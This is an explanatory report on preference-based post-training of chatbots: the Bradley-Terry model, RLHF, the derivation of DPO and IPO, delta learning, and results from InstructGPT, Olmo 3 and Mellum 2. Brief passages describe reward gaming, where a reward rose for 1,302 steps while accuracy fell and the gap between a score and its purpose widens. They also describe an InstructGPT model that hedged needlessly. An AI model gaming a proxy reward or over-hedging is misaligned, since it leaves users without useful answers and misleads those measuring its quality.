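# Why chatbots are trained offline on preferences, and what fixed data cannot teach them

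## What is preference-based training, and when is it offline?

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers apply it once the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The training is offline when the model learns only from responses and judgements that someone recorded beforehand. It is online when the model writes new responses during training and people, or another model, score them. Researchers apply the word "offline" to different parts of the process, so the same procedure can be called offline in one paper and online in another.

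### The chatbot as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

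The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the full response is their product, 0.18. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe a language model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each available action a probability. The paper counts each token as an action, but preference training more often counts the whole response as one action, since raters judge finished responses. This makes the problem what statisticians call a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a prompt, makes one choice and gets one judgment.

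The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes some responses more likely makes others less likely. Each stage of training changes these probabilities using a signal from a different source.

Pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to copy example responses, and preference training follows. Many developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on the model's code, and the result serves as the reward. The sequence varies by developer. Lambert reports in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that, after SFT, the open model Olmo 3 went through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on recorded comparisons.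 Liquid AI used a variant of DPO on its LFM2 model before a final RLVR pass.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The pair does not show how much better the chosen response was, or whether either response was good.

To learn from such data, a developer needs some assumption that connects the quality of responses to the choices raters make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

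$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as rewards of −1 and −2, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward, only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt.

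The model makes strong assumptions about people's preferences. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also treats disagreement as noise. When half the raters strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the fitted reward difference is zero, just as it is when every rater is indifferent. Theorists sometimes loosen the formula. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), for example, allows any increasing function in place of the sigmoid. That changes how a gap in reward translates into a probability, but each response still has a single score.

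### The two-stage RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, summarises the standard version. The SFT model writes pairs of responses to prompts, and human labellers pick the one they prefer from each pair. The developer then trains a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For each pair the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$, where $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores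 it one point lower, in which case training pushes the model towards the opposite ranking.

In the second stage the reward model stands in for the labellers. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high scores. The cycle repeats many times. Its target is the KL-regularised objective:

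$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice the developer subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that the policy writes twenty times as often as the reference model does loses 0.3 points of reward. The policy therefore gains from the change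 only if the response scores high enough to outweigh that loss.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason reflects a limit of fixed data, because a reward model becomes less reliable as responses differ more from those the labellers compared.

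### Fixed and fresh data

Preference training uses responses and judgements of those responses. Each can be fixed in advance or produced during training. Three combinations matter in practice.

| Setting | Source of the responses | Source of the judgements | Offline part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses, fixed labels | People or models, before training began | Recorded labels | All of the data |
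| Fresh responses, fixed labels | The current policy | A frozen reward model fitted to recorded labels | The preference data behind the reward model |
| Fresh responses, fresh labels | The current policy or a recent version of it | New judgements on the new responses | None, if the judgements keep coming |

DPO on a recorded dataset is the standard case of fixed responses with fixed labels. The policy trains on a file of preference pairs and generates no responses during training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes this condition with a log in which one starting policy $\pi_0$ generates every response, and the model fitted afterwards has no influence on the log. If the trained policy develops a bad habit that doesn't appear in any recorded response, nothing in the file can correct it directly.

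The RLHF pipeline described above combines fresh responses with fixed labels. According to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), developers typically train the reward model offline and then use it to supply rewards in an online phase. The policy's own responses are scored, including its new mistakes, but the reward model extrapolates those scores from old comparisons. If every response in the recorded pairs was a paragraph or shorter, and the policy starts to write two-page answers, the reward model will still score them because it can score any text, but no labeller ever compared answers of that length. Scoring a million such answers adds no human judgement to the training. If the labels were too few, or biased towards confident-sounding prose, that defect affects the scores the reward model gives to every fresh response.

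Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an online learner has an obvious advantage over a learner with a fixed dataset because it observes the true reward of whatever it tries. In RLHF, the online learner's reward model comes from the same preference pairs that the offline learner uses, so it is not obvious that fresh responses should help at all. In their experiments, Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the same loss function for both algorithms and changed only the source of the responses, which was a fixed dataset for the offline algorithm and the current policy for the online one.

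With fresh labels, labellers judge responses from the current policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* formalises this as a series of rounds. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the developer receives a new preference label, adds it to the accumulated data and refits the reward. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round. If the policy has begun to write two-page answers, labellers see them and can mark them down.

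Few developers could afford to ask people for a label at every training step, so they usually collect new data in batches. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), a survey, describes production services that store feedback, train on it and redeploy the model periodically. Iterative DPO is similar. The policy writes a batch of responses, judges label them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the process repeats. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) ran it for three iterations as a comparison for several offline methods. Within each round the policy trains on a fixed file, as in offline DPO, and the data change only between rounds. Offline and online training are therefore two ends of a scale, and a method's position on it depends on how often the data are updated with responses from the current model. A developer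 who trains once on an old log of user reactions is at the offline end, even if the log came from live conversations.

How fresh a label is also depends on its source. According to *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), researchers running online versions of DPO-like methods have taken labels from reward models, people and other language models. If a reward model is fitted only once, to the recorded pairs, training still relies on fixed labels, even if the method is called online. A language model used as a judge is harder to classify. Its judgments do not come from the recorded pairs, so it can catch errors that those pairs would miss, but it usually does not change during training, and any blind spots it has remain.

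### Two vocabularies

Papers disagree about what to call the mixed case, in which the responses are fresh but the labels are fixed. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) classifies methods by how the developer gathers data for the reward model, so it calls the standard pipeline "offline RLHF" even though the policy generates new responses throughout the second stage. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) classifies methods by the responses the policy trains on, so it calls the original RLHF "online" and DPO "offline". The 2023 survey lists PPO among the algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, although PPO is designed to learn from the current policy's own samples. In this report, offline training means training the policy only on responses and judgements recorded beforehand, so RLHF with a frozen reward model counts as online training with fixed labels.

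The related terms on-policy and off-policy describe where the responses came from. On-policy responses are written by the model in training, or by a very recent version of it. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, because an online method may also train on responses from earlier stages of the same run. Offline data can also start out close to on-policy. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, sampled several attempts at each task from its SFT model, scored them with a language model, and paired the two best with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO. These pairs were samples of the model's own behaviour at the first training step, but they stayed fixed as each later step changed the policy.

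Papers also disagree on whether DPO is reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues call their algorithm "RL-free", and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) likewise places it under supervised learning. *OffSeeker* calls it a "widely used offline RL method", and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, includes it among its methods and derives it from the KL-regularised objective above. Both classifications are reasonable, because the first is based on the procedure and the second on the problem being solved. DPO's training step resembles fitting a classifier, with no loop in which a policy acts and receives rewards. But DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, and its data match what Zhan and colleagues define as offline preference-based reinforcement learning, where the learner has pre-collected comparisons and no further contact with the environment.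 Their lower bounds, which tie success to how well the data cover the target behaviour, apply to that setting whatever the algorithm is called.

This report follows the narrower usage because it makes the two kinds of training easier to compare. Reinforcement learning means training in which the policy generates responses and learns from the rewards they receive. RLHF means the two-stage pipeline with a reward model, and DPO on a recorded dataset is offline preference training.

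## Why train a chatbot on preferences at all?

A developer can teach a model what a good answer looks like in several ways. People can write answers for the model to copy, or a programmer can write a formula that scores answers on features such as length. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. A judge can also read two answers and pick the better one. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) separates the main methods by what they teach: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement, as checked by a program.

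Much of what people ask of a chatbot is a matter of taste in this sense. A request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal, for example, has no single correct answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports how contractors sorted the requests that customers sent to early versions of the model. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of them and brainstorming another 11.2%, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

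### Why no formula scores a good answer

A hand-written reward has to measure quality by something a program can count. It might measure politeness by the number of courteous phrases and helpfulness by the number of steps in a set of instructions, but both counts can rise while the answer gets worse. Refusals are even harder to score, because the right response depends on what the user is trying to do. Rewarding refusal whenever a prompt contains the word "kill" would teach the chatbot to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process, but penalising every refusal would teach it to help someone who wants to poison a person.

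People struggle with such definitions too. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their labellers to mark whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. Comparison avoids part of this difficulty. A rater who picks the better of two answers weighs accuracy, tone and length together, and nobody has to decide in advance how much each should count.

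Hand-written rewards can still work against one narrow, visible habit. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a JetBrains coding assistant with one version meant to answer directly. In an early reinforcement learning run, that version began to reason aloud in its answers, repeating "wait". The developers then cut the reward for correct answers according to how many words like "wait", "hmm" and "actually" they contained. Near the end of training, maths answers contained an average of 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 without it. The rate per thousand characters differed less, 0.21 against 0.75, so much of the improvement came from shorter answers, which suited a model meant to be brief. But the penalty only counts words on a list, so a model could still ramble in other words.

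Such gaps between the score and its purpose can grow during training. Verma, who trained models on rewards computed by programs, reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### What copying leaves out

People can demonstrate good answers without a formula for what makes them good, just as someone can write a good condolence letter without defining one. But somebody has to write each demonstration, and choosing between two answers usually takes less time and skill than writing a good one. Most people can tell which of two wedding speeches is funnier, but few could write the funnier one in ten minutes. This rule of thumb fails when the quality of an answer is hard to see. A rater who can't program, for example, may prefer the code with the clearer comments and miss the bug. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items that needed expertise they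 lacked.

Copying also limits a model, because one that copied its demonstrators perfectly would write only as well as they do. A rater can recognise an answer as better than anything she could have written, so comparisons can in principle train a model to write better than its raters.

A comparison also includes a worse answer, which the model can be trained to avoid. Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly and briefly 30% of the time, correctly but at tedious length 30% of the time, and fluently but with an invented citation 40% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the brief answer raises its probability, so the combined probability of the other two must fall. But the example doesn't show that an invented citation is worse than tedious length. If the fabricated answer shares most of its wording with the brief one, training on the brief answer may even make the fabrication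 more likely. A preference pair with the brief answer as chosen and the fabricated one as rejected trains the model directly against the fabrication. When the model wrote both answers, the pair also contains a mistake the model actually makes, which a careful person's demonstration would not.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI used both kinds of data in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They trained the reward model on rankings of model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking nine answers takes much less work than judging 36 separate pairs, but each answer appears in many pairs. When the researchers shuffled the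 pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they grouped all the pairs from a prompt into one training example.

Contractors agreed with one another on the labels 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, and the researchers collected only one label for most comparisons. They then trained the policy with PPO against the reward model, as in the two-stage pipeline described earlier.

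The best-known result is that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preferences, because InstructGPT had also trained on the demonstrations and GPT-3 had not. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. This comparison is fairer, but InstructGPT still learned from more prompts and used about twelve times as much fine-tuning compute.

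InstructGPT was trained to win labellers' approval, which was also the main measure of its success. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data, and who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But both groups could share a bias, and the labelling instructions could introduce one. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is why the model hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately.

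### Delta learning in Olmo 3

InstructGPT's preference stage added new answers as well as new judgements. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, compared copying and preferring more closely by using the same good answers for both. They started from a development version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and they took the good answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger open model. One run continued supervised fine-tuning on those answers. The other used DPO, with the Qwen3-32B answer to each prompt as chosen and an answer from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B as rejected.

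| Benchmark | Starting model | Further SFT on Qwen3-32B answers | DPO, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
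| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

Copying lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised it on seven and lowered it on MMLU, BigBenchHard and IFEval. On IFEval, DPO scored lower than copying did.

A strong model's answers are evidently not always good material for further imitation. Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, well above the model trained on its answers. Even so, Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that those answers were poor targets for imitation because they were weaker than the examples their model had already learned from.

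The DPO run is based on delta learning, the idea that how useful a preference pair is depends mainly on the difference between the two answers, and much less on how good either one is. As a rough picture, suppose a model's answers score 70, the chosen answer scores 68 and the rejected one scores 35. Copying the chosen answer pulls the model down towards 68. Training on the pair can move the model above 70, because it learns the direction of improvement from 35 towards 68 and can go further that way. Qwen3-0.6B averaged only 35.1, so the difference in reasoning quality was large.

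This is good evidence that a model can learn from answers that are useless for copying if each is paired with a rejected answer. It is much weaker evidence for the value of human preferences, because no person compared the answers. The researchers labeled the larger model's answer as better on every prompt, including any where the small model was right. The ten benchmarks mostly have correct answers and don't measure tone or how well a model handles a delicate request. Besides using rejected answers, DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning by discouraging the model from moving away from a reference model, which could explain part of the gap between the two runs.

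### Where checking has replaced preferences

Preference training has become less common for tasks with checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent projects to build reasoning models skipped preference tuning, which researchers had mainly seen as a way to match human values rather than add capability. Kojic and colleagues skipped it for Mellum 2 too, going straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts covering code, maths, tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and multiple-choice knowledge questions. They reasoned that a program could check every prompt unambiguously, so they didn't need a separate reward model whose noise might swamp the training signal. Avoiding that noise is a real advantage when labellers agree only about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did. Kojic and colleagues slightly overstate the case, though,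 since their verification system included a language model that graded free-form answers.

The choice served Mellum 2's main purpose. The version that answers directly improved from 43.1 to 66.3 on a test of multi-turn tool use and from 29.9 to 41.7 on competition maths. But the share of harmful responses on the safety benchmark HarmBench also rose, from 8.4% to 23.1%, and the share of false premises the model caught fell from 24% to 18%. A simple explanation for the safety result is that general chat and safety examples appeared only in supervised fine-tuning, while the later stage rewarded completed tasks and had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its earlier behaviour. Kojic and colleagues instead connect the result to a known tendency of preference-optimisation stages to loosen refusals, but Mellum 2 had no such stage. They report no run with one, so we don't know whether training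 on preferences would have prevented the damage.

Olmo 3 shows a similar tension. When Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to instructions that a program can check, scores rose on IFEval but fell on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat answers. A broader mix of tasks, including chat answers scored by a language model, preserved both scores in that experiment. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version, however, the preference stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8, even though that stage also included chat prompts. Maths scores kept improving during reinforcement learning.

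A program can check that an answer stays under 100 words, contains valid JSON or passes a set of tests, but not whether an explanation suits a beginner, a condolence message sounds sincere, or the chatbot should have asked a question before answering. It can detect a refusal, but not whether the request deserved one or whether the wording would insult an innocent user. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this limit before verifiable rewards became popular. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, most of which could be scored automatically. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Those models were trained to imitate example answers, so the result doesn't test reinforcement learning, but it shows how poorly the easily scored tasks represented what customers wanted.

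### From human raters to AI judges

The case for preferences so far rests on people's ability to recognise a better answer, but language models increasingly make that judgement. Olmo 2 and Tülu 3, two earlier open model projects, collected answers from a varied pool of models and had a language model judge them. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined AI-judged pairs with pairs built by the model-size rule. During reinforcement learning, they also used Qwen3-32B to score open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1. The same model, in its reasoning mode, had written the chosen answers for Olmo 3's reasoning version, so it influenced the training twice.

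An AI judge is cheap enough to label far more answers than people could read. Its labels reflect human preferences only indirectly, through the human writing and ratings it learned from and the instructions in its prompt. A developer can find out whether the labels match what people would choose only by asking people to judge a sample of the same pairs. With the model-size rule, even that indirect link is missing. "Chosen" means only that the larger model wrote the answer, so "preference" describes the format of the data more than its source.

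Human labels also reflect the preferences of a particular group rather than humanity as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned InstructGPT to contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and who followed instructions the researchers wrote. Still, forty people make many different mistakes, and some cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A single judge model that is biased toward long answers will repeat that bias in every label. If the developer then measures progress with a benchmark whose judge has the same bias, longer answers will look like better ones.

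## How does a model learn from recorded comparisons alone?

An offline developer has a fixed file of preference pairs, whether people or a judge model picked the better answers. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, which trains the policy directly on such a file, by solving the RLHF objective algebraically. Their solution shows that a policy and its reference model together define a reward function, so a developer can fit the policy to the recorded choices without training a separate reward model.

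### Deriving the DPO loss

For one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, the KL-regularised objective of RLHF is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy that maximises this has a simple form. Take the probability that the reference model gives each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

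$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

We can show that no other policy does better by solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

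Nobody can compute this policy directly, because the normalising term $Z(x)$ adds up a contribution from every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula instead, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

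$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The unknown term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$r(x, A) - r(x, B) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

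The sigmoid of this difference is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, now written entirely in terms of two language models. Any policy therefore implies a set of preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, learning the best policy is equivalent to learning the raters' true preferences, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. DPO adjusts the policy until the preferences it implies fit the recorded choices as closely as possible:

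$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the file of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the RLHF formulas, where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat{r}$ the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to give a response, and negative when it is less likely. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. At each training step, the policy and the reference model only compute the probabilities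 of recorded responses.

This substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the policy can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model can be written in this form, apart from a constant that can differ between prompts. This constant doesn't affect the predicted preferences or the best policy.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. For the rewards to imply a 73% preference for the chosen response, they must differ by 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities must grow by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes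 to each token can produce changes on this scale because they multiply. Raising the probability of every token by 10% makes a 100-token response almost 14,000 times as likely.

### What each training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair affects the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_l) - \hat{r}(x, y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

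Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. But the loss depends only on the gap between them, so it can fall even while both probabilities fall.

The sigmoid at the front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. If the implicit reward of the rejected response is higher by 2, the weight is 0.88, and if that of the chosen response is higher by 2, the weight is 0.12. When the chosen response leads by 5, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate. This is plausible, because a log-probability has no lower limit, and an update of constant strength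 can keep lowering the probability of the rejected response long after the policy has learned the comparison.

The same weighting makes DPO sensitive to bad labels. If a rater clicked the wrong button, but the policy has learned from similar pairs that the "rejected" answer is better, DPO gives the mistaken pair a large weight.

Because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model, it can rank a pair correctly even when the policy writes the rejected response more often than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the chosen one, and training has reduced this to 100 times. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly and the weight has fallen below 0.5, but the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response.

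### What β controls

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and raters prefer A 73% of the time, so A's reward is higher by 1. The formula for the best policy then gives odds of $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favor of A. When $\beta$ is 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the policy gives A 73% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds are 7.4 to 1 and A's share is 88%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 and the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

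A modest majority among raters can become near certainty in the chatbot because the penalty for moving away from an even split is small when $\beta$ is low. If the policy always gives A, its average reward rises by 0.5. The KL divergence from the even split is only 0.69, so the penalty is 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A low $\beta$ therefore makes almost any reward difference worth acting on, even when more than a quarter of raters would have preferred the other answer. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratios, so a smaller $\beta$ requires larger log-ratios to produce the same implied preference, which lets the policy move further.

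A higher $\beta$ preserves more of the reference model's variety, along with its faults. If the reference model in this example wrote B more than 7.4 times as often as A, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would still favour B, even though most raters preferred A. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, the best DPO policy favours the less popular answer whenever the reference model favours it by a ratio greater than the majority-to-minority vote ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$.

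*Explicit Preference Optimization* raises a different objection, that DPO changes the model's behavior even where the reference model already matches the raters. If raters prefer A 73% of the time and the reference model already gives A at that rate, DPO with $\beta$ at 1 aims for 88%, because it applies the reward on top of the reference model's existing preference. The paper proves that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can both improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor and leave it unchanged on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. The shift to 88% is a fault if the chatbot's answers should vary as tastes do, but an improvement if it should usually give the most popular answer. RLHF with the same reward and $\beta$ has the same optimum, so the objection applies to the shared objective as much as to the offline method.

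### One-sided labels and the squared loss of IPO

In that example, A was preferred 73% of the time, which implies a finite reward difference. If A beats B in every recorded comparison, no finite difference fits. The loss for such a pair approaches zero only as the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, increasing the gap between the log-ratios from 10 to 50 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.007, and increasing it to 100 cuts it to 0.00005. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect on the pairs where the data look most certain.

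Much of that certainty comes from having few labels. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent raters will all choose A about half the time, and the data will show a unanimous preference. When a developer collects only one label per pair, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite even where the best fit to the data would make them infinite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Their argument is about the best possible fit to the data, and real training may stop well short of it. A network also shares its parameters across prompts, so opposite labels on similar pairs partly offset each other. But a large model trained for long enough can memorise individual pairs.

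Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the unbounded Bradley-Terry reward with a response's chance of beating a random response from the policy that produced the data. This chance can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always keeps some force. The loss for each pair is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

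The coefficient $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$, and $1/(2\tau)$ is the target for the gap between the log-ratios. If the gap exceeds the target, the loss rises and training reduces the gap. The two-response example shows where the target comes from. If A always beats B and the data contain both equally often, A beats a random response 75% of the time and B does 25% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Dividing the difference, one half, by $\tau$ gives the target.

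The table shows how often the best policy gives A under each loss when the reference model gives A and B equally often.

| Raters who prefer A | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 88% | 61% | 91% |
| 80% | 94% | 65% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% | 99.3% |

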